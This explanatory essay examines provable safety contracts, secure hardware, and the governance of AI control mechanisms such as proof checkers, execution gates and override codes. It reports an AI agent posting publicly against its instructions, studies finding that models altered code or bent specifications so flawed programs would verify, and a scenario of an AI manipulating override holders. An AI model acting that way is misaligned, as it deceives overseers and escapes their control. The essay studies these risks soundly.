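Necula and Lee's checker was a program running on an ordinary workstation, and the tools in the recent tests are programs too. Anyone who controls the computer can replace such a checker or switch it off. For a provable contract, the checker must be inside a device that its owner cannot alter, and the valve, the drone's motors or the chip's processors must respond only to that device.

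Some of the parts already exist. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected area of a chip that stores secret keys and performs cryptography, and devices that erase their keys when someone tampers with them. Both are useful mainly for checking signatures and attestation. The flexHEG's guarantee processor would be a natural place for a proof checker, but the complete device is still a proposal.

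In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro listed building a framework for provably compliant hardware among the problems they hoped other researchers would solve. A proof about software treats the computer as an ideal machine, but a proof about a physical device also has to limit how far its motors, valves and circuits can depart from the mathematical description. Tegmark and Omohundro listed trustworthy sensors as a separate problem, since someone can feed a camera false images.

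For narrow rules, engineers already have much of what they need. Dalrymple and colleagues call it routine to write safety specifications for automatic controllers, and mention guarantees that a robot will avoid collisions or that a drone will stay within a safe region. Checking proofs for rules this simple is unlikely to be too slow, since a 1996 workstation could check a packet filter's proof in 3 milliseconds. A small sealed computer between the gauge and the valve could enforce the 90-liter limit. But someone with a wrench and a length of pipe could bypass it and fill the tank, a weakness it would share with the earliest PALs.

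## How a valid proof can still permit a harmful action

A device that checks every proof correctly can still let the tank flood the floor, even if nobody tampers with the tank. The checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but some of those premises are claims about the world that may be false.

The device in the previous section had sensor readings *o*. It permitted action *a* if every outcome that the world model M predicted, starting from every state in S(*o*), met the specification *R*. Let *s*′ be the state the world is really in and *p*′ the outcome that will really follow. The action is harmless only if *p*′ is harmless, and the proof ensures this only when three further conditions hold:

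- *s*′ is in S(*o*). A false sensor report can break this condition.
- *p*′ is in M(*s*′, *a*). A world model that predicts wrongly breaks this one.
- Every outcome that meets *R* is harmless. This fails if the specification omits something that matters.

The tank from the previous section holds 100 liters, and its specification keeps the level at or below 90. A specification fault occurs if people drink from the tank and someone has connected its supply pipe to a contaminated source. The device still opens the valve because the specification limits only the water's level, not its quality. A model fault occurs if the water is clean but a worn valve lets in 7 liters a minute when the model assumes at most 5. Opening the valve for five minutes then takes the tank from 60 liters to 95, even though the specification and the gauge are correct.

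Some proven guarantees have failed in practice because the model behind the proof was faulty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware.

### A gauge stuck at 60 liters

Suppose instead that the gauge has jammed at 60 liters while the tank has filled to 80. A command to open the valve for five minutes arrives with the same proof as before that the final level will be at most 87 liters. The checker finds every step correct, so the valve opens. At the full 5 liters a minute, it adds 25 liters to the 80 already in the tank, which holds only 100, so 5 liters spill onto the floor.

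The proof relied on the premise that the gauge is accurate to within 2 liters. For a reading of 60, S(*o*) contains only levels from 58 to 62, so the proof did not cover the true level of 80. A better prover would not have helped, because the proof was already valid.

The engineer could have allowed for an error of 20 liters. The device would then have refused the command, because the level could have been as high as 80. But even with an accurate gauge, the device could never have opened the valve for more than two minutes at a reading of 60, or at all once the reading reached 70.

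Accurate sensors are not enough to prevent a harmful action either. At Goldsboro the pressure switches correctly detected a fall, but it was a mistake to assume that a falling bomb meant a crew had dropped it.

### What a signed reading shows

The engineer could give the gauge a secret key and have it sign each reading along with the time. A valid signature on "gauge 7, 60 liters, 14:05" then shows which gauge produced the reading. An intruder who taps the cable can no longer change 80 to 60 or resend yesterday's reading.

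A signature does not help with a jammed gauge, which uses its genuine key to sign a false number. The signature confirms which instrument sent the reading, much as an authority check confirms that an order came from the president. Someone who wants to deceive the device doesn't need the key, because he can hold down the gauge's float or put a photograph in front of a camera that signs its pictures.

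Tegmark and Omohundro suggest "provably valid sensors", which would use several instruments and check that they agree. They also want a formal framework for measuring and improving the reliability of sensor information. Their goal is "extremely high confidence" in the state of a physical system, which is less than certainty.

A proof could cover much of what happens inside the instrument, such as whether the software converts the float's position into liters correctly or whether the key ever leaves the chip. It could also cover how a device combines several readings. Suppose the tank has three gauges, at most one of them is broken, and the working ones are accurate to within 2 liters. The middle reading then always comes from a working gauge or lies between the readings of two working gauges, so it is within 2 liters of the true level. With readings of 60, 79 and 81, the device uses 79, assumes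 the level could be as high as 81, and refuses the five-minute command.

However, "at most one is broken" is another premise about the world. If sediment blocks a pipe that feeds two of the gauges, the readings might be 60, 60 and 81, and the valve would open because the middle reading is 60.

The device could use the highest reading instead, which is safe as long as one gauge works. But a single gauge stuck at 95 would then keep the valve shut until someone repaired the gauge.

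### Modeling a lander, a virus and a person

Water in a tank is easy to model, but Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, doubts that the method extends to the dangers people worry about most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, quotes his argument that proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

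One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified its onboard software, but *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes him as saying that the guarantee covered only the program's internal design. It did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer running the program.

Dickson also argues that a good model is useless without detailed data about the starting conditions. He thinks that predicting what a new virus would do to people would require simulating an entire human body, so he does not expect provably safe DNA synthesizers. Even if someone produced a proof for such a synthesizer, he asks how a buyer would know that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

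Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks some papers claim far too much for it. He argues that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He says that proving synthesized DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

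Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, argues in reply to these critics that a model has to be accurate but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. A model is called a sound overapproximation if its predicted outcomes always include the real one, along with others that may never happen. "At most 5 liters a minute" is a sound overapproximation if the valve is in good order.

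Ammann applies this idea to viruses. A device would compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a body, and check whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect anyone. She admits that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies and that her wider plan for using it is beyond current capabilities. The test is a far smaller task than the one Dickson describes, but it needs a reliable answer for every pair. It also covers only infection, so DNA that codes for a poison could still pass.

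Her coauthors also allow for models that are sometimes wrong. Suppose the chance of a model error is at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a property proved for *n* steps should then hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the gauge or the valve departs from the model in one opening out of 10,000, and the valve opens ten times a day, the probability that the guarantee holds for a full year is 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 69 percent. The rate of departure, ε, cannot be derived from the proof and has to come from experience with real gauges and valves.

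This partly answers Dickson's complaint that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe notes in a reply to him that the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate. That fairly describes Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, but it fits Tegmark and Omohundro less well, since they write that an AI system "can't do what's provably impossible" and present this as a guaranteed solution.

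Ammann would add a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings and switches to a cautious mode if they disagree. Such a monitor could have caught the stuck gauge. Suppose the valve always lets in at least 4 liters a minute. If the tank had started between 58 and 62 liters, it would hold at least 66 after two minutes, and a working gauge would read at least 64. The gauge still reads 60, so the monitor shuts the valve. By then the true level is at most 80 + 10 = 90 liters, so the tank doesn't overflow.

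A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The remark about monitoring seems wrong, since the guarantee depends on the model, which monitoring tests. The doubt about overapproximations is more serious, particularly for people. Another commenter on the same essay asked how anyone would produce an overapproximation of human psychology. "This person might do anything" is sound and easy to produce, but a device that used it would block almost any action that gave a person the chance to cause harm.

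Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. They argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route.

Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but concedes that it is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. By that standard, a nuclear strike is a very poor candidate, because so much depends on how an enemy leader responds.

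### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He wants to begin with infrastructure that AI systems might attack, and to prove, for example, that software has no security holes or that a chip does not leak its keys. Engineers could design new systems with the proof in mind instead of having to verify existing software.

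Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that this work need not wait for a formal definition of "Don't harm humans", since proofs about things that are easy to specify could greatly improve safety. This is convincing for software, because a serious security hole in a power station is worth closing even if no one can model a virus.

The reply also narrows the original promise. In Tegmark and Omohundro's story about terrorists, the design software had to prove that a virus was safe for people, which Dickson considers hopeless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest first step, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer could write that rule as a list of forbidden DNA sequences, but a new pathogen not on the list would pass.

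### A proportionality rule for a strike

Tegmark and Omohundro want precise launch conditions in hardware, and the obvious condition to try is that the strike be lawful. Part of that is easy to write. "Congress has declared war" could be a signed record that the device checks, although this would be one more signature. Proportionality is much harder. A first attempt might be:

Permit(*strike*) = yes, if *H* ≤ *k* × *V*.

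Here *H* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *V* is the expected military advantage, and *k* is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify.

To calculate *H*, planners could divide the area around the target into zones. If zone *i* contains *N*ᵢ civilians, and each has a chance *q*ᵢ of dying, then

*H* = *N*₁*q*₁ + *N*₂*q*₂ + …

Suppose the target is an air base. Some 2,000 civilians live close enough to have a 50 percent chance of dying, and 10,000 live farther out and have a 10 percent chance. *H* is then 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 deaths. For *V*, suppose planners count the days the base will be out of action and expect 40. The rule permits the strike if *k* is at least 50 deaths per day. If someone sets *k* to 50, a proof exists and takes one line. If someone sets it to 49, there is no proof. (These figures are illustrative.)

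The checker would do this arithmetic perfectly. The difficulty is in the terms.

| Term | Kind |
|---|---|
| The weapon's yield, the target's position, the distance to the nearest town | Measurable |
| How many civilians will be in each zone at the moment of the explosion | Forecast |
| How many will die from blast, fire and fallout | Forecast |
| How long the base will be out of action, and how that will affect the war | Forecast |
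| Whether later illness, hunger or the enemy's retaliation counts as harm from the strike | Contested judgment |
| What counts as a unit of military advantage | Contested judgment |
| The value of *k* | Contested judgment |

Cautious assumptions would make the device too strict. If it used the highest plausible number of deaths and the lowest plausible advantage, it would forbid any strike that put even one civilian at risk, because the aircraft might already have left the base and the advantage would then be zero. The law is less strict because the legal test is based on the harm and advantage that the attacker expects. A device could use expected values too, but somebody would have to supply the probabilities, and that might be the same staff who want the strike approved.

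For the contested terms, engineers might train a neural network on past legal judgments and let the specification use its answer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked, and put those with such learned parts at level 4. The proof would show that the network had classified the strike as "not excessive", but not that the classification was right, just as the attorney general's code would not show that his legal opinion was right.

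Another option is a proxy, a measure that is easier to obtain and usually tracks what matters. The rule might limit the number of registered residents within 10 kilometers of the target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgment in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A planning system that searched for permitted targets would tend to find places where the register undercounted people, such as a base beside a new refugee camp.

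### A pressure limit and an exclusion zone

"The pressure in this vessel never exceeds 8 bar" contains one measurable quantity and one fixed number. "This drone never enters the area marked on the map" is almost as simple. If the drone's position is measured to within 20 meters and it needs 30 meters to stop, the device has to start braking when the measured position is 50 meters from the boundary. People who disagree about politics, law and war would still agree on whether the drone had crossed that boundary.

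Such rules still depend on judgment, but people exercise it beforehand, when they choose the number or draw the map, and they can choose badly. If a maintenance crew replaces the vessel with one that can withstand only 6 bar, every proof about the 8-bar limit remains valid, but the new vessel may burst.

A narrow rule can also replace a broad one. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative specifications, which are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. Instead of defining proportionality, engineers could forbid a warhead from arming within 100 kilometers of any town on a list. That would rule out the strike on the air base and most others that kill large numbers of civilians, but also many lawful ones. It would not prevent a strike on a fleet at sea that started a nuclear war.

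### Specifications that miss the point

Even for short programs, people and machines can write a specification that does not match the intended behavior. Suppose a programmer wants a program to sort a list of numbers but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that deletes every number and returns an empty list meets this specification, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

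*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three things people may mean when they call AI-written code "verified": the verifier accepted it, the code is tied to a stated specification, or the specification expresses the intended meaning. An automatic test for the presence of a specification is a poor guide to its meaning, because the test can accept a statement that is true of every program and reject a meaningful condition written in an unexpected place.

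*Spec-Harness* (2026) scored 14,934 machine-generated specifications that a verifier had accepted. About 26 percent were empty, either because they made no claim about the program's result or because the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. About 65 percent met the study's threshold for correctness by passing at least three quarters of the checks that gave a clear answer. The remaining 9 percent or so made a claim but fell below that threshold.

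A correct specification can still be too weak to be useful. Many specifications in the study accepted wrong outputs as well as right ones, like the rule that let the sorting program return an empty list. Others had a starting condition that excluded every valid input. For one of the systems tested, this was true of 91 percent of the verified specifications that made a claim about the result. A tank rule of this kind would be "if the level is below zero, the valve stays shut", which is easy to prove but never restricts anything.

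*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined the specifications that models write for faulty programs. Only about a quarter of the programs received a specification that was both well-formed and consistent with the requirement. In many other cases the verifier rejected the program, which is the safe result. Less often, it accepted a faulty program, usually because the model had adapted the specification to the program's mistake. For example, if a tank controller wrongly stopped at 95 liters, the model might write 95 into the specification even though the requirement called for 90.

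*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that the models' errors were mostly of a less dangerous kind. They struggled to write specifications that compiled and gave the verifier enough information to complete a proof, but only a small fraction of the specifications were logically inconsistent. A device that requires a proof will not act if the specification is unusable. An inconsistent specification is worse because contradictory premises can be used to prove anything, including "this action is safe".

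These results all concern machine-written specifications, so they do not show how often people make the same mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep people in charge of specifications, with AI systems helping them to include everything that matters. The AI systems could help by presenting awkward cases. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to generate surprising implications of a draft, and *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which running code exposed specification errors that a language model judge had missed.

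An engineer who tests the tank's specification with a final level of 105 liters will see that it correctly forbids this. To discover that it permits contaminated water, she or her AI system has to come up with a test for contamination.

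## Who may set, change or override the safety specification

The engineer who discovers that the tank's specification permits contaminated water will want to add a rule about water quality. A proof can't establish that her new specification is right, because proofs only test actions against a specification that people have already chosen. The device can check whether she is authorized to change the specification, so these changes rely on an authority check even though individual actions rely on proofs.

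Her manager could use the same power to get around the device. It blocks a six-minute opening of the valve because the level could reach 92 liters, and the limit is 90. The manager can't forge a proof, but if he can edit the specification, he can raise the limit to 95, and then a valid proof exists.

He could also edit the world model instead of the limit. If he changes the valve's maximum flow from 5 liters a minute to 4, the highest possible level becomes 62 + 24 = 86 liters, and the device opens the valve under the original rule. Changing the gauge's stated error from 2 liters to zero also works, because 60 + 30 is exactly 90. An auditor who watched only the specification would miss both changes.

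In the earlier example of a strike on an air base, anyone who could raise *k* from 49 to 50 deaths per day could make the strike provably permissible.

### Rules for changing the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro propose to control changes to the safety specification with provable meta-contracts, secure hardware that governs how people create and update other provable contracts. A meta-contract might define a voting procedure for amendments or require every contract to obey local laws. They suggest that a meta-contract at the highest level might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy.

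If *R*′ is a proposed new specification, a meta-contract could have this form:

U(*R*′) = yes, if at least *k* of the *n* approvers sign *R*′, and *R*′ satisfies *Q*.

Checking that an amendment has *k* signatures is an authority check. Testing the new rule *R*′ against *Q* is a compliance check, applied to a rule instead of an action. Suppose the tank has five approvers, including the manager, any three of them can amend the specification, and *Q* caps the limit at 95 liters. The manager then needs two allies to raise the limit to 94, and he can't raise it to 110 even if all five approve. The meta-contract must also cover the world model, or he could still edit the flow rate by himself.

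A device can easily test whether a limit is above 95. Testing whether a contract respects basic human values is at least as hard as testing whether a strike is proportionate. A faulty formula at this level would affect every contract below it.

Someone must also decide who may amend the meta-contract. If three of the five approvers can amend it, they can delete the 95-liter ceiling or remove the other two from the list. The plant could require all five signatures for such changes, or build the meta-contract permanently into the hardware. But if the plant later installed a 500-liter tank, a permanent ceiling would leave most of it empty.

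### Signatures on a new rule for AI chips

Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules for flexHEGs, the proposed sealed devices for AI chips. The options range from a chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an amendment procedure in which the device computes a fingerprint of the new firmware and checks the attached signatures against it. The device ignores signers who are not on its list, counts each signer once, and accepts the update once it has counted the required number of signers.

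The number of votes required can depend on the change. Adjusting a parameter within a set range might need a modest majority, while replacing the whole system might need a supermajority. An update can also change who may approve later updates and how many votes they need, so whoever can pass such an update can take control of all later ones.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a basic arrangement for international use:

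- The approvers are a few major states or blocs, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. The manufacturer puts their public keys into each device during assembly.
- Each version of the rules expires, perhaps after three months.
- A majority of approvers can extend the current version if they can't all agree on a new one.

Under this arrangement, no state can impose a rule alone or disable everyone's chips by refusing to sign a renewal. But a new restriction passes only if the approver most willing to accept risk agrees. Smaller states might act together as one approver.

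Unanimity also makes a bad rule or a software flaw harder to fix. A state that secretly found a flaw freeing its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign the repair, leaving every other state bound. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to many key states. A lower threshold for repairs would help, but someone would have to define "repair" so that new restrictions could not pass as one.

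A newly signed rule also has no effect until owners install it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore suggests that each operating license specify the oldest version of the rules a device may run. With three-month licenses, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licenses would reduce that delay but create more work for owners.

Requiring more signatures on a new rule makes the rule harder to adopt, but requiring more signatures on a license makes it easier to stop a chip. If all five governments must sign the license, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing, whereas if one signature is enough, all five must refuse.

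Dalrymple's original design included something like *Q*, a set of restrictions on future rules, such as a ban on forcing devices to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language that could define a "backdoor" or "phoning home", and a bottom layer of firmware that had to be right the first time because nobody could ever update it. Even if this worked, they see little guarantee that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit that power.

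They find it more practical for owners to bind themselves for a fixed period. Two rival states could take turns committing part of their chips to a rule, each promising to renew well before its commitment ran out. If one state failed to renew on time, the other would have some warning before the commitment expired.

### One payment through a gate that checks both

A gate can combine the two checks for each action. In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues at a Chinese security company published *From Intent to Execution Grant*, which specifies a gate for high-risk actions that AI agents propose, such as moving money or deploying software. The paper illustrates the design with one payment.

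**Identity and scope.** A company's treasury sends an authenticated request. The request allows a transfer of at most 10,000 USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar) from one account to a recipient called Alice within 1,000 seconds.

The request becomes one exact action, a transfer of 7,500 USDC to Alice with a fee of at most 25. The gate would reject a transfer that left the amount or recipient to be filled in later. The gate also computes a fingerprint of the complete action, so any later change is detectable.

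To check the current state, the gate receives records showing that Alice is an approved recipient and that enough people have approved the transfer, along with a snapshot showing 10,000 USDC in the account. It blocks the transfer if any of this evidence is missing, expired, contradictory or of unknown status.

The payment to Alice must satisfy two policies. The root policy limits transfers to 10,000, and the operational policy, which covers day-to-day restrictions, limits them to 9,000. The operational policy can only add restrictions, so if someone raised its limit to 12,000, the gate would still refuse any transfer above 10,000. The payment passes both policies, and the gate produces a record of how it reached the decision that another program can check.

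The gate then issues an execution grant, a single-use permission to make this transfer. Immediately before the money moves, the gate checks that the action, the policies, the evidence and the account's state still match and that the grant has not expired. If someone has replaced Alice with Bob, or changed either policy, even to a more lenient version, the gate blocks the transfer and the agent has to start again.

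Checks on the treasury's identity and the colleagues' approvals establish authority, while checks on the balance and the limits establish compliance. But the gate has no world model and accepts the declared effect of the transfer without verifying it, so every check still passes if Alice plans to hand the money to a criminal gang.

Wu and colleagues wrote a small program for this one kind of transfer and tested it themselves. It gave the expected result in all 34 tests with valid, altered or malformed inputs and in all 15 checks of cases such as expired or reused grants. In each of 100 trials with 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, exactly one request succeeded. In another 100 trials, they tried to use a grant and revoke it at the same time, and no transfer followed a revocation.

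These results are good evidence for the narrow claim that the rules are precise enough to run as software. A second program checked the first program's decisions, but the same team wrote both, and they share some code. The tests moved no real money. During development, the two programs classified a request with an empty target differently, which suggests that independent teams would find more ambiguities.

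The design leaves the most important questions to other people: whether the root policy is right, whether the evidence is true, and whether the original request matches what the treasury meant. If a clerk enters the wrong recipient at the start, the gate will protect that mistake from later changes. Anyone authorized to replace the root policy can also raise the 10,000 limit.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal AI agent had posted publicly against its instructions. The agent had access to post but not permission, and no control stopped it. The breach alone does not show that the content was harmful or that the agent understood it was disobeying. A gate like Wu and colleagues' would have prevented the post only if its policy covered public posts and the agent had no other way to publish.

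### A proof of permission

A device can receive a valid proof that has nothing to do with safety. In proof-carrying authorization, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the requester supplies credentials and a logical argument that the access policy permits the request, and a trusted verifier checks the argument.

For the tank, such a proof might run as follows:

1. The director may order the valve open.
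2. The director has signed a statement giving the shift manager the same power until Friday.
3. Today is Wednesday, and the shift manager has signed this command.
4. Therefore the policy permits this command.

Every step of the proof is correct, and would still be correct if the tank were already full, because the proof establishes only that the shift manager's power comes from the director. It differs in this from proof-carrying code, which establishes what a program will do.

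The method is still useful where authority passes through many people. A US missile crew could use it to check the president's own signature and each delegation below it, not just the war room's codes, though the crew would still have no evidence that the strike was lawful.

An access policy could include facts about the tank, for example by allowing the shift manager to open the valve only if the final level will stay below 90 liters. The proof would then need the arithmetic about gauge and flow as well as the signatures, and would cover both authority and compliance. A proof's label is therefore a poor guide to which check it performs, and someone has to read its premises and conclusion to find out.

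### When the proof is missing, late or wrong

Under the always/never requirement, a nuclear weapon must always work when its use is authorized and never otherwise. More reliable parts can help meet both halves of the requirement, but when a check gives no answer, the device must still either permit or refuse use. Refusing guards against unauthorized or accidental use but may block authorized use, and permitting does the reverse.

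Suppose a command arrives without a proof of safety. The device could refuse by default, permit by default, or let a person decide.

| What has gone wrong | Refuse by default | Permit by default | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds a proof | The command stops, even if it is harmless | The command goes ahead, even if it is harmful | A person decides |
| The proof arrives after the deadline | The action comes too late to help | The action has already happened | A person can act in time, without the proof |
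| The proof is valid but relies on a false premise | The command goes ahead | The command goes ahead | The command goes ahead unless someone notices and can stop it |

Neither default helps in the last row, because the device cannot detect that anything is wrong. If the gauge has jammed at 60 liters and an operator can see water near the brim, she needs a way to stop an action the device has approved.

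For the other rows, the better default depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that an unproven command is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm, and *D* the cost of refusing a harmless command. Refusing is then better on average if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a flood is 100 times as bad as a delay. The device should then refuse whenever *p* is above about 1 percent. But if the tank feeds the fire sprinklers in a burning building, and an empty tank would be 100 times as bad as a flood, the device should permit the command unless *p* is above about 99 percent. The command and the tank are the same in both cases, so a default set in advance can be right on most days but disastrous during a fire.

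The US nuclear system uses both defaults. A weapon stays locked without its code, but officers presume that an order is lawful. People who disagree about stricter checks often disagree about *D*, the harm from failing to launch when a launch is justified, which engineers cannot measure.

A device that refuses one command can still accept a safer one. The tank's device, for example, rejects a six-minute command but accepts one for five minutes. Wu and colleagues likewise require a safer alternative to go through every check in their gate as a new action.

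The baseline ruleset for AI chips is another compromise. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that it could slow a chip without stopping it. The baseline would have to be strict enough that owners would lose more than a little by ignoring later rules, but permissive enough to differ clearly from a shutdown.

### What an override code does

An override lets someone carry out an action that fails the compliance check. If A is the authority check, C the compliance check, and O means that someone has entered a valid override code, the rule "A and C" becomes:

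Permit = A and (C or O).

If O is yes, C does not matter. For a person who holds both the normal credential and the override code, the device is an ordinary lock again. The code allowing a president to bypass the attorney general during an attack would have had the same effect.

An override could loosen the rules instead of removing them all. The plant could write a second specification for emergencies that allows up to 98 liters, and the override code would switch the device to it. A six-minute command would pass because the level could reach at most 92 liters, but an eight-minute command would fail because the level could reach 102. This preserves part of the compliance check, but the override works only if the author of the emergency rule foresaw the emergency. If a fire broke out on the floor below and the operators wanted the tank to overflow, the 98-liter limit would stop them.

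The override could expire after an hour or work only once, like an execution grant. This helps against slow or repeated harm, such as the harm done when an operator leaves the override on for months. It offers almost no protection against an action that does all its damage at once, such as a missile launch, because a single use is enough.

**Approvers.** Suppose five officials hold override keys. Each has a 10 percent chance of giving in to a threat, and each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in a real emergency. If these chances are independent, the number of keys required has the following effects. (These figures are also illustrative.)

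| Keys required | Chance that someone who threatens all five gets enough keys | Chance that too few officials are reachable in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys looks like a good compromise if the five officials would fail independently of one another, but that is doubtful. One threat against the whole plant might frighten all five, and one power cut might make all of them unreachable.

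An override that can only stop an action needs fewer approvers than one that can start it. The operator who sees water near the brim should be able to shut the valve by herself, because a mistaken shutdown only causes a delay. The plant could therefore require one key to stop the flow and three to start it. This doesn't work where stopping is dangerous, as with sprinklers during a fire.

### Emergencies, faulty rules and misuse

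The best argument for an override is that people write specifications before they know what will happen. Whoever wrote the tank's rule was thinking about floods and may never have thought about a fire. A better prover would not help, because the device would be correctly enforcing a rule that did not fit the situation.

The rule may also contain a simple mistake. If someone types 9 liters instead of 90, the device will reject almost every command until the approvers sign a correction. Getting their signatures might take an afternoon at a water plant, but it could take months if every major state had to sign. An override would let urgent work continue in the meantime.

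The first argument against an override is that it puts back in control the kind of person whom Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to bribe or blackmail. An AI system that could not prove its action safe could get around the need for proof by convincing the holder of the override code that there was an emergency. It might not have to lie, since a real emergency could justify an override for one purpose and provide cover for another.

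Routine use of the override is a less dramatic danger but perhaps a more likely one. Suppose the device refuses ten harmless commands a day and the operator overrides each refusal. After a year he has entered the code 3,650 times without causing a flood, so he has little reason to think carefully about the next refusal. The Minuteman launch code is a warning, since on Blair's evidence it did not restrain the crews until 1977.

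Frequent overrides can at least show that a specification is too strict. If the device keeps refusing harmless six-minute commands, the plant should install a better gauge or have its approvers amend the rule. An amendment takes longer than an override, but several people examine it and the compliance check stays in force.

That makes an override hard to justify for a DNA synthesizer that refuses to make a possible pathogen. Few emergencies would require that particular sequence before anyone could review the rule, and a mistake could be irreversible. An override is easier to justify for the tank, where an error would only wet the floor. Nuclear retaliation is a harder case than either, because a president who believed that missiles were ten minutes away would have no time to amend a rule or find out whether the warning was true.
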